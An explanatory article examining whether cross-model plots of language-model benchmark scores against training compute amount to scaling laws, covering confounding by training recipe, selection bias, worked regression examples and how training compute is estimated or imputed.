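# Cross-model plots of benchmark scores against training compute, and whether they are scaling laws

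## Scaling laws, and what changes when the models come from different developers

In machine learning, a scaling law is an equation that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers first worked out scaling laws from models they had trained themselves for that purpose. Many now fit similar curves to large language models that other people trained and released. They plot all the models' scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, against the computation used to train them, and draw a line through the points.

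*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) contains a typical example, a plot of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen team and many smaller developers. Each point shows a model's training compute and its share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. The compute axis is logarithmic, meaning that each step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. A linear axis would be hard to read, because a model at the 95th percentile for compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. A single S-shaped curve runs through the points. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with about 5,000 models that already had scores and 2,000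 that the team tested itself, but its curves follow the upper edge of the points instead of the middle.

### The two axes

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, which training sets. Its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate of training compute multiplies the two together and then by six:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the six comes from. When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds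 four more.

Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 2 trillion tokens (D), so its training compute is 6ND = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A worked example in the European Commission's guidelines on AI models, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which matches 6ND. The formula leaves out a little of the arithmetic. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted each kind of operation separately for six models and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. Errors are larger when someone has to guess N or D.

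The score on the vertical axis often has a floor above zero. MMLU, the older exam on which MMLU-Pro builds, offers four answers to each question, so a model that guesses gets about 25%, which is the exam's chance level. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collects scores for 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of several sizes that one developer released together and trained in nearly the same way. One of these families, Pythia, runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Its largest model used about 166 times the compute of its smallest, but every MMLU score the paper lists for the family is between 24% and 27%, so the extra compute produced no visible improvement on this exam.

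Researchers usually rescale benchmark scores before fitting a curve, so that lucky guesses don't count as ability. If g is the chance level and y the raw score, the corrected score is (y − g)/(1 − g), which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score. Llama 2 7B scores 43.8% on MMLU, where the chance level is 25%, so its corrected score is also about 25%.

### What a controlled scaling law holds fixed

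The original scaling laws described loss, not benchmark scores. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in a large body of text.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They kept nearly everything else the same. The text came from one collection of web pages, they used one tokenizer, and almost all the models were Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They found that, with the best model size for each amount of compute, loss falls as a power law in compute, in proportion to C^−0.050, which is a straight line on a chart with both axes logarithmic. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Making the network deeper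 or wider at the same number of parameters changed the loss by only a few percent.

Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, of up to 16 billion parameters, and asked how best to divide a given amount of compute between a larger model and more text. In one of their experiments they set nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. They also fitted an equation to all their final losses:

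L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 represents the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is not fully predictable. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as it trains on more tokens. Hoffmann's group recommended increasing parameters and tokens in about equal proportion. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's group had recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann's group attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the step size shrinks during training. Kaplan's group had used one schedule for all their models, and Hoffmann's group found that the schedule should match the number of tokens in each run.

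In a controlled scaling law, researchers train the models for the purpose, vary the scale, and either hold the training recipe fixed or adjust it by a set rule. The recipe is everything about how a model is trained apart from scale, such as its data, architecture, optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) and any later tuning. Some of these settings have to change with size for the larger models to be tested fairly.

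The fitted numbers in a scaling law depend on the training recipe. Kaplan's group warned that some of their constants depend on how text is split into tokens and have no fundamental meaning. Hoffmann's results imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, but the experiments in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), on other datasets, put the best ratio at 10 to 12. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law papers, trace such disagreements to the choice of equation, the training setup and the method of fitting. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, applied Hoffmann's equal-budget fitting method to noise-free artificial data and still found systematic errors in the model sizes it recommends.

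### Why benchmark scores need an S-shaped curve

A power law fits loss well, but it cannot fit a benchmark score directly. At the low end, scores can stay near chance over a wide range of compute, as Pythia's do. They then climb, but cannot exceed 100%.

A power law in loss can produce an S-shaped curve in benchmark scores. Suppose that a model's loss on the correct answers falls towards zero as A/C^α, where C is training compute and A and α are positive constants. Loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, so the probability of a correct answer is exp(−A/C^α). This probability is close to zero when compute is small and approaches one as compute grows. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, it follows a Gompertz curve, which is a slightly lopsided S. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) proposes this as the reason benchmark scores look S-shaped on such charts.

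In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested this same formula in controlled experiments at Apple. Their 130 training runs used the same architecture and, for the main fit, a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the curve to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by two percentage points on average and by at most 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. Benchmark scores can therefore follow a scaling law quite closely when the training recipe is fixed, at least when extrapolating that far.

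Cross-model studies mostly use a close relative, the logistic curve, because a change of scale turns it into a straight line. The change is to log-odds. If y is the corrected score, written as a number between 0 and 1, then

logit(y) = ln(y/(1 − y)) = a + b · log C

with the logarithm of C taken to base 10. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2, and 10% has about −2.2.

The slope, b, is the gain in log-odds from ten times more compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate it at 0.789 for MMLU-Pro. That would take a model from 10% to about 20%, from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%, so the same slope raises scores more in the middle of the scale than near the top. The intercept, a, sets the height of the line. Taken literally, it is the log-odds of a model trained with a single operation, which is why it tends to look odd (−21.10 in the same study). If two lines have the same slope,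 the one with the higher intercept gives a better score for the same compute.

Both numbers depend on the recipe, so Ruan and colleagues write the equation with a separate a and b for each model family. In their data, the smallest and largest Llama 2 models differ by exactly a factor of ten in compute, and their corrected MMLU scores, 25% and 60%, give a slope of about 1.5. A line through the smallest and largest models of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family has a slope of about 1.0. At the compute of Llama 2 7B, which had a raw score of 43.8%, the Qwen1.5 line passes through a raw score of about 56%. Each line is drawn through only two points, so the second digit of each slope is unreliable, but the lines are clearly different.

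### One line through many recipes

A cross-model fit is a curve fitted to results from existing models from different developers or families. It uses the same equation as a controlled scaling law, but the models differ in ways that were not controlled. The fit either ignores these differences or tries to correct for them. Owen made fits of this kind in 2024 for MMLU and for BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks.

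Besides compute, the models on such a plot can differ in training data, architecture, tokens per parameter, post-training, release date, preparation for the test, testing protocol, and the source of the compute figure. Any of these that changes along with compute is a possible confounder, meaning that its effect on the score can be mistaken for an effect of compute. The following five models, from the data of Ruan and colleagues, are plotted at nearly the same training compute.

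| Model | Developer and year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6ND (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-4B | Alibaba, 2024 | 4 billion | 2.4 trillion | 600 | 5.8 × 10^22 | 56.5% |
| Falcon-7B | Technology Innovation Institute, 2023 | 7 billion | 1.5 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10^22 | 27.8% |
| OPT-66B | Meta, 2022 | 66 billion | 0.18 trillion | 2.7 | 7.1 × 10^22 | 27.0% |
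| Gemma-2B | Google, 2024 | 2 billion | 6 trillion | 3,000 | 7.2 × 10^22 | 41.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Meta, 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 43.8% |

OPT-66B and Gemma-2B used nearly the same training compute, but OPT-66B is a large model trained on relatively little text and Gemma-2B is a small model trained on much more. The kind of data also varies, as other families in the same collection were trained mainly on code, on multilingual text, or on text generated by other models.

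Post-training is tuning done after the main text-prediction stage, such as training a model to follow instructions. Most models on large public leaderboards have been post-trained, and often many of them are versions of the same base model. In Mertens and colleagues' data, 770 of the leaderboard's entries derive from 211 base models, and versions of the same base model can have the same compute figure but different scores. Some developers also train their models more than others do on the kind of question used in a benchmark.

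The scores and compute figures also come from mixed sources. Most of the MMLU-Pro scores in that study come from one leaderboard that used one procedure, but some were reported by the developers themselves. For a second benchmark, of hard mathematics problems, one source gave each model four solved examples before the question and another gave none. For compute, Mertens and colleagues took token counts from papers and developers' pages where they could, and used outside estimates for large proprietary models, whose makers publish neither N nor D.

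All this shows up as scatter around the line. The vertical distance from a point to the line is its residual, and ordinary regression picks the slope and intercept that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. In the equation of Mertens and colleagues, which also has a constant for each major developer and each release period, the predicted corrected score for Llama 2 70B is roughly 16%. It scored 30%, so its residual is positive. GPT-4.5 scored 85%, a little below its predicted 90%. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the equation accounts for. It is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the equation does no better than giving every model the average score. The equation of Mertens and colleagues has an R² of 0.526. Ruan and colleagues found values above 0.9 within single families, where the recipe hardly changes, for a summary measure drawn from several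 benchmarks.

People make cross-model plots anyway, mainly because most of them have no alternative. Few researchers outside the large companies can pay for hundreds of training runs, and the model families that developers release tend to have only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable curve. The Llama 2 family covers a factor of ten in compute, while the public models that Ruan and colleagues collected cover a factor of nearly 50,000 and could be used without any new training. Even a company's controlled experiments use far less compute than its competitors' best models. Apple's largest runs used about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, and the estimate for GPT-4.5 is some 100,000 times that. Zhang and colleagues add that somebody with a compute budget wants to know what score a finished model is likely to reach with current post-training, which a scaling law for the loss of models before post-training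 does not predict.

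## Three questions that one fitted line is asked to answer

People use the line in a cross-model plot to answer at least three different questions. Some want to estimate another model's score from its training compute. Some want to know the best score that anyone gets with a given amount of compute. A developer may want to know how much its own model would gain if it repeated the same training recipe with ten times the compute. The answers can be quite different on the same plot, and only the developer's question is about cause and effect.

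### What would answer each question

Predicting another model's score from the fitted line requires a representative sample of models and a new model from the same population. It doesn't require a theory of why scores rise. Models with more compute might score higher mainly because their developers are rich and do everything well. Compute would still be a good predictor of the score, just as a child's shoe size helps predict how well the child reads.

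Both conditions are harder to meet than they sound. Many points on a leaderboard are versions of one base model, so a fair test of the line holds back all the models built on a given base model, rather than points picked at random. The line's accuracy also depends on which population the new model belongs to. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, identified the base models behind 3,360 entries on a public leaderboard and compared the eight most common ones. For five of them, scores on the leaderboard's six benchmarks varied together in nearly the same way, but the other three each had a different pattern. The team then hid some scores of models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and estimated them from the other scores. The errors were notably smaller when they used only models built on Qwen2.5-14B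 than when they used the whole leaderboard. Next year's models are another new population, so a line that is accurate for today's models can still mispredict their scores.

The best score at a given amount of compute lies on the upper edge of the points, not on a line fitted through their middle. Finding that edge takes many models at each level of compute, because the best of a hundred models will usually beat the best of five trained with the same compute. Zhang and colleagues, whose curves follow a high percentile of the scores, say that their method "does not claim compute is the only driver". They say the curves describe the models they observed, and note that a recipe missing from the sample could do better with the same compute.

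The developer's question needs a comparison that a cross-model plot hardly ever contains. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a change to a training recipe as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, for that same recipe. Applied to compute, this gives

gain = E[score with 10C | recipe] − E[score with C | recipe]

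where E is the average over repeated training runs. The ideal experiment would train the recipe several times with each amount of compute and compare the averages. Nobody can afford this for the largest models, so researchers fall back on smaller controlled runs or on model families. A family comes close to the ideal, but not all the way. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text. Going from 8 to 405 billion parameters therefore multiplied the compute by about 50 but also cut the number of tokens per parameter by the same factor. "The same recipe with more compute" has no exact meaning until someone says how to divide the extra compute between a larger model and more text.

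### How a line through several recipes gets the slope wrong

Suppose that there are only two recipes, an old one and a better new one, and that ten times more compute helps both equally. Write x for log C to base 10, y for the log-odds of the score, and q for the recipe, with q = 0 for the old one and q = 1 for the new one. Then

y = a + b·x + γ·q + e

Here b is the within-family slope, which is the answer to the developer's question. γ is the advantage of the new recipe at equal compute, and e is everything else. Someone who ignores the recipe and fits one line through all the points gets the pooled slope, which in ordinary regression is cov(x, y)/var(x), the covariance of compute and score divided by the variance of compute. Putting the equation for y into this expression gives

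pooled slope = b + γ · cov(q, x)/var(x)

as long as e has no connection with compute. Statisticians call the added term omitted-variable bias. Its fraction is itself a slope, the one from a line of recipe against compute, so it measures how much better the recipe gets, on average, with each factor of ten along the horizontal axis. If the recipe does not get better or worse along the axis, the term is zero, and the pooled slope is correct however much the recipes differ.

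Six invented models show the size of the problem. Family B is newer than family A and has better training data.

| Family | log C | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | −2 | 12% |
| A | 22 | −1.5 | 18% |
| A | 23 | −1 | 27% |
| B | 23 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 24 | 0.5 | 62% |
| B | 25 | 1 | 73% |

Within each family, ten times more compute adds 0.5 to the log-odds, so b = 0.5. At 10^23 FLOP, where the two families overlap, B is ahead by 1, so γ = 1. For the pooled line, the average of x is 23 and the average of y is −0.5. The deviations of x from its average are −2, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 2, and those of y are −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The products of the paired deviations add up to 8 and the squared x deviations add up to 10, so the pooled slope is 8/10 = 0.8. The formula gives the same result, since the slope of recipe against compute is 0.3 and 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.8. The squared y deviations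 add up to 7, so R² = 8²/(10 × 7) ≈ 0.91.

At 10^23 FLOP, the three questions now have different answers. The expected score on the pooled line is 38%, while the best score is 50%, from recipe B. A developer who scores 27% with recipe A would reach 38% with ten times the compute, but adding the pooled slope's gain to 27% gives 45%.

The error grows as the line is extended further. At 10^27 FLOP, the pooled line gives log-odds of 2.7, a score of 94%, while family B's own line gives 2.0, or 88%. Family B gains 0.5 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute, so to close the gap of 0.7, its developer would need 10^1.4, or about 25, times as much compute as the pooled line implies.

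The extra steepness comes from the difference between the families. Their averages lie at x = 22 and x = 24, and the line through those averages has a slope of 1.0. The slope within each family is 0.5. Since 60% of the variation in compute is between the families and 40% is within them, the single fitted line has a slope of 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The between-family share is probably much larger in real collections. A family such as Llama 2 covers only a small part of the compute range of the models that Ruan and colleagues collected, so the slope of a single line through all those models would mostly reflect differences between families.

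The bias can also make the line too flat if the smaller models have the better recipe. If the new family spans 10^21 to 10^23 FLOP and the old one spans 10^23 to 10^25, the slope of recipe against compute is −0.3, and the pooled slope falls to 0.2. If the new recipe's advantage is 2 instead of 1, the pooled slope falls to −0.1, so the line slopes downwards even though more compute improves scores with either recipe.

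| Old recipe, log C | New recipe, log C | Advantage of new recipe | Within-family slope | Pooled slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–23 | 23–25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.91 |
| 21–23 | 21–23 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 23–25 | 21–23 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 23–25 | 21–23 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.04 |

The last row is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend inside every group reverses in the pooled data. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) turns this into a test for regression lines by comparing the sign of the pooled slope with the average sign of the slopes inside the groups. The test catches only reversals, so it passes the slopes of 0.8 and 0.2, which have the right sign but are off by more than half.

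R² doesn't indicate why the line has the slope it has, either. The fit with the highest R² in the table is 60% too steep. The second and third rows have the same R², but the slope is exactly right in one and less than half the correct value in the other. A high R² does help predict the score of another model from the same population.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, made the same comparison with real models. It combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale for 179 models, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart. A single line through all the models with compute estimates rises by about 0.51 units for each factor of ten in compute. Within the original LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, the slopes are about 0.41, 0.46 and 0.28, an average of 0.39. The team had expected the pooled slope to be too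 high, because later models also have better algorithms. Their estimate of algorithmic progress depends on which slope they use. With the family slopes, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, and with the pooled slope only about 2.7-fold. However, each family has only four models, and the Llama 2 slope lies inside the confidence interval of the pooled one, so the evidence that the pooled slope is too high is suggestive but not strong.

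The formula assumes that the slope is the same for every recipe, and it is not clear how far that holds. Whitfill and colleagues fitted one shared slope to results for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Once each combination of family and benchmark had its own constant, the shared slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation, and for 95% with a correction for the changing ratio of tokens to parameters. But in the study by Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1's slope is only about 60% of Llama 2's. König and colleagues note that when the effect of a change differs between recipes, a pooled analysis can at best recover an average over the recipes in the sample, which may be wrong for every one of them.

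### What else changes along the axis

The most obvious confounder is calendar time. Newer model families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. König and colleagues attribute this to better architectures and algorithms, and to training data that developers increasingly tune to resemble benchmark tasks. The compute used in the largest training runs has also been growing, by about fivefold a year according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

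A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If a plot has one leading model per year, compute grows fivefold each year, and better recipes are worth another sixfold increase in compute (the central estimate of Ho and colleagues), then each fivefold step along the axis brings the benefit of a thirtyfold increase. The slope is then log 30/log 5, or about 2.1, times as steep as it should be. The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with a range of 1 to 50 across the three families. In their data the pooled slope was only 1.3 times the average within-family slope, possibly because real collections also contain many small recent models, which weaken the connection between date and compute.

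Developers' wealth and skill are harder to measure. A rich company can pay for a large final training run, but also for much other work that the compute axis doesn't include. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went into the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, generating synthetic training data and similar work. If this spending improves the training recipe, rich developers' models will be larger and also better for their size, and the pooled slope will be too steep.

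Differences between developers might also flatten the line. Mertens and colleagues found weak signs that developers of smaller models get more out of their compute. They restated each developer's advantage as a compute factor, the multiple of compute that would give the same gain in score. Developers whose models were ten times larger had a compute factor 6.6 points lower, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

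Whether the benefit of all those experiments counts as bias depends on the question. Whitfill and colleagues ask what would happen if compute grew more slowly across the board, for experiments as well as for final runs. Their measure of performance is the time horizon, meaning the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. In their model, slower growth in compute hurts twice, because final runs grow more slowly and because researchers find better algorithms more slowly. The growth rate of the time horizon is

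(effect of compute with algorithms fixed) × (1 + λ/β) × (growth rate of compute)

where λ/β is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in experimental compute. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI, which would make the total effect nearly twice the fixed-recipe effect. The model assumes that compute, not the number of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. With researchers added, halving the growth of compute alone reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. So for a question about the whole industry, a steep trend line that includes better algorithms may be closer to the truth than the slope within a family. It is still too steep for a developer who plans to repeat one run with more compute.

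Data quality can also bias the fitted line in either direction. Wealthy developers can afford better text and more filtering. But some developers train small models on the output of larger ones, which is called distillation, and these small models benefit from compute that is not counted in their own training compute. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their main analysis for this reason, although they say it is often unclear from public information which models are distilled. Data quality is also difficult to correct for, because analysts can only adjust for a confounder that someone has recorded, and König and colleagues note that developers often keep the mix of training data secret even when they release the model.

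### Developers choose what to train and what to release

Epoch AI notes that developers run smaller experiments, often called "derisking runs", before a large run. They can then decide how much compute to use once they have an idea of how good the recipe is, so compute is not assigned at random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out how this affects the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study that inferred the rate of progress from existing models' losses, sizes and dates. The study let algorithms improve smoothly with time, but had no term for differences in algorithm quality between labs in the same year.

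The direction of the resulting error depends on how the labs behave. If the labs with the largest datasets also have the best algorithms, the regression overstates the effect of data, because it attributes some of the algorithms' gains to data. The regression understates the effect of data if labs with superior algorithms see no need for huge datasets because they are already ahead. Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and dates and an invented hidden quality for each model. The true rate of progress in the simulation was 45% a year, but the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and the logarithm of dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much hidden quality varies, which Whitfill had to assume.

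One comparison with real data suggests a large error. In controlled experiments, the reducible part of the loss falls as a power of the number of training tokens, with an exponent of about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. Taken at face value, this would mean that the 2024 study overstated algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two kinds of study differ in many other ways, and the 2024 study attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

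GPT-5 is an example of a better recipe on a smaller run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. New post-training methods for reasoning could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the compute in the main text-prediction stage. OpenAI focused on those methods because they gave better returns, and it lacked the time and experimental compute to apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5. A line plotted through the two models slopes downwards, but its slope doesn't measure what more compute would have done for either recipe.

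The plots also include only released models, and this selection can change the slope even if recipe quality is unrelated to compute. Suppose that developers train nine models, three each at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The expected log-odds are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the true slope is 0.5. By chance, one model at each level scores as expected, one scores 1 higher and one scores 1 lower. If developers release only models that score at least 50%, five remain, including only the best of the three smallest, and the slope through them is 0.29. If developers instead release every model except the 10^25 FLOP one that scored below expectations, the slope is 0.73.

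Nobody outside the companies knows how many models they have held back, though some disappointing ones do come out. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he thinks OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, and OpenAI released it anyway. Developers can also select among scores. König and colleagues cite evidence that some labs test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best result. A high published score then partly reflects how many attempts the developer could afford, and developers who can afford many attempts can usually afford large training runs too.

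### From a good fit to a cause

People who treat a cross-model line as a scaling law rarely spell out their reasoning. Written out in full, it would go something like this:

1. The points lie close to a line.
2. They would not do so unless compute affects scores, scores affect compute, or something else affects both.
3. Scores cannot affect compute, because training comes before testing.
4. Nothing else that affects scores changes enough along the compute axis to produce the line.
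5. The slope for the whole collection applies to each recipe in it.
6. So ten times more compute would raise this developer's log-odds by the slope.

Controlled experiments had established that compute helps before anyone drew these plots, and that finding is not in dispute. The weak part of the argument is the step from there to a particular number.

Premise 1 is often true, but the worked example satisfies it with an R² of 0.91 and still has the wrong slope. Premise 2 leaves out selection, which can distort a fitted line or even produce one when neither variable affects the other. Premise 3 holds for the final score but not for the expected score, which developers can estimate before they commit the compute. Premise 5 fails if model families have different slopes.

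The argument depends most on premise 4, which corresponds to exchangeability in causal inference. Here, exchangeability means that high-compute models would have scored the same, on average, as low-compute models if they had been trained with as little compute. König and colleagues stress that no amount of data on existing models can test this, because nobody observes what GPT-4.5 would have scored with a thousandth of its compute. Support has to come from experiments or from knowledge of how developers make their choices. Whitfill suggests looking for something that changes a developer's compute without changing the quality of its algorithms. A late delivery of chips might qualify.

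The best defence of premise 4 is the range of the compute axis. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the best-scoring model of the last period used nearly 5,000 times the compute of the best-scoring model of the first. Over the same time, progress shared by all developers was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The most efficient major developer had a compute factor of about 61 relative to small developers, and models from the same developer differed by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Mertens and colleagues conclude that growth in compute dominates the other influences.

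The formula for the bias supports part of this. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, the bias is at most the standard deviation of the recipes' effect on log-odds divided by the standard deviation of log C. The standard deviation of log C in these data is about 0.95, if its distribution is roughly bell-shaped. The factor of 41 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5 in log-odds. If hidden differences between recipes were that large, the slope of a simple line could be off by at most about 0.5 for each tenfold increase in compute, and by about 0.16 if their correlation with compute were 0.3. The team's estimated slope is 0.789, so on these assumptions the effect of compute would still be positive in the worst case, but its size remains quite uncertain.

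The assumptions are also generous. The factor of 41 comes from the regression's residuals, which exclude any part of recipe quality that rises with compute because the slope already includes it. The true differences between recipes could therefore be larger. The three compute factors of 7.5, 61 and 41 also multiply to almost 19,000, which is more than 5,000, although few pairs of models would differ by all three at once.

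The comparison is also somewhat circular. To convert an advantage in log-odds into a compute factor, Mertens and colleagues divide it by the slope and raise ten to the resulting power. If the slope is too steep, every factor comes out too small, and compute looks more dominant than it is. When the team fitted only the larger half of the major developers' models, the slope was 0.467 instead of 0.789. With the lower slope, the log-odds advantage they convert to a factor of 41 would become a factor of about 530.

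A wide range of compute also makes the recipes at the two ends less likely to be comparable. A developer can afford to try many recipes at 10^22 FLOP, but only a few companies have trained a model with more than 10^26, and they did so recently, with their latest methods. Adjusting for recipe requires models with the same kind of recipe at both low and high compute. Nobody has used a 2022 recipe to train a model with as much compute as GPT-4.5, so no point on the plot shows how much of GPT-4.5's score is due to compute alone.

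## How training compute is estimated, and what errors do to the line

Anyone with access to a model can rerun a benchmark, but outsiders usually can't check how much compute was used to train it. Thompson (2026), who runs the website LifeArchitect.AI, says the leading companies have mostly kept their training details confidential since around 2023. For many of the best-known models, the horizontal position on a cross-model plot is therefore an estimate, sometimes a very rough one.

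### Parameters, chips and money

If a developer publishes the numbers of parameters and training tokens, 6ND gives the compute. Text that the model reads twice counts twice. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents a database of more than 3,000 models, this kind of counting is the preferred method, because the main alternative usually needs a guess about how hard the chips worked. The alternative starts from the hardware:

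C = number of chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that chips reach. It is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other. For the largest version of Image GPT, a 2020 image model, OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work on Nvidia's V100 chip. OpenAI did not say that it used 16-bit numbers, but Epoch AI assumed that it did, and that utilization was 30%. The V100 can do 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. For MedBERT, a medical language model, not knowing the number format makes the estimate uncertain by up to a factor of four.

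Sometimes the only evidence of a model's training compute is what the training run cost. Dividing that cost by the hourly rent of a chip gives the number of chip-hours. At $2 an hour, $30 million pays for 15 million hours on Nvidia's H100. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of its peak speed, the run uses 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI used a known training cost and a cloud company's prices to estimate 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and its estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

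Epoch AI labels each entry in its database with a confidence level, and each level stands for a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31.

### Compute figures that come from benchmark scores

When a developer publishes too little for any of these methods, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from the model's benchmark scores, a method called imputation. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose training compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. The estimate is the median across all the benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method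 gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It imputed the compute figures for seven of them from benchmark scores: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GLM-4-Plus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. It combined imputation with other evidence for two more, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2.

Such a figure can be useful, but not on a plot of scores against compute. If the fitted line is logit(y) = a + b · log C, the imputed value is

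log C = (logit(y) − a)/b

and a point with this value lies exactly on the line, whatever the model's real compute was. With a median over several benchmarks, it lies close to the line instead of exactly on it. Either way, the point looks like a confirmation of the line, but it contains no independent information about compute.

Imputing compute from benchmark scores can hide differences between training recipes, as the invented families A and B from the previous section show. Family A's line has a slope of 0.5 and passes through log-odds of −1 at 10^23 FLOP. Suppose that B's developer keeps its compute secret, and somebody imputes it from A's line. The three B models have log-odds of 0, 0.5 and 1, so they are assigned 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times their real compute. All six points now lie on A's line, with an R² of 1, and the plot attributes the effect of B's better recipe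 to extra compute.

Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the model came out later than the others and probably needed less compute than its scores would suggest. In its documentation, Epoch AI also tells users to leave its imputed values out of any analysis of benchmarks against compute, and the database has a field for filtering them out. Imputed values do less harm in other kinds of chart. In a comparison of Chinese and other models, Epoch AI added 11 of them to a plot of compute against release date, which involves no benchmark scores, and the results hardly changed.

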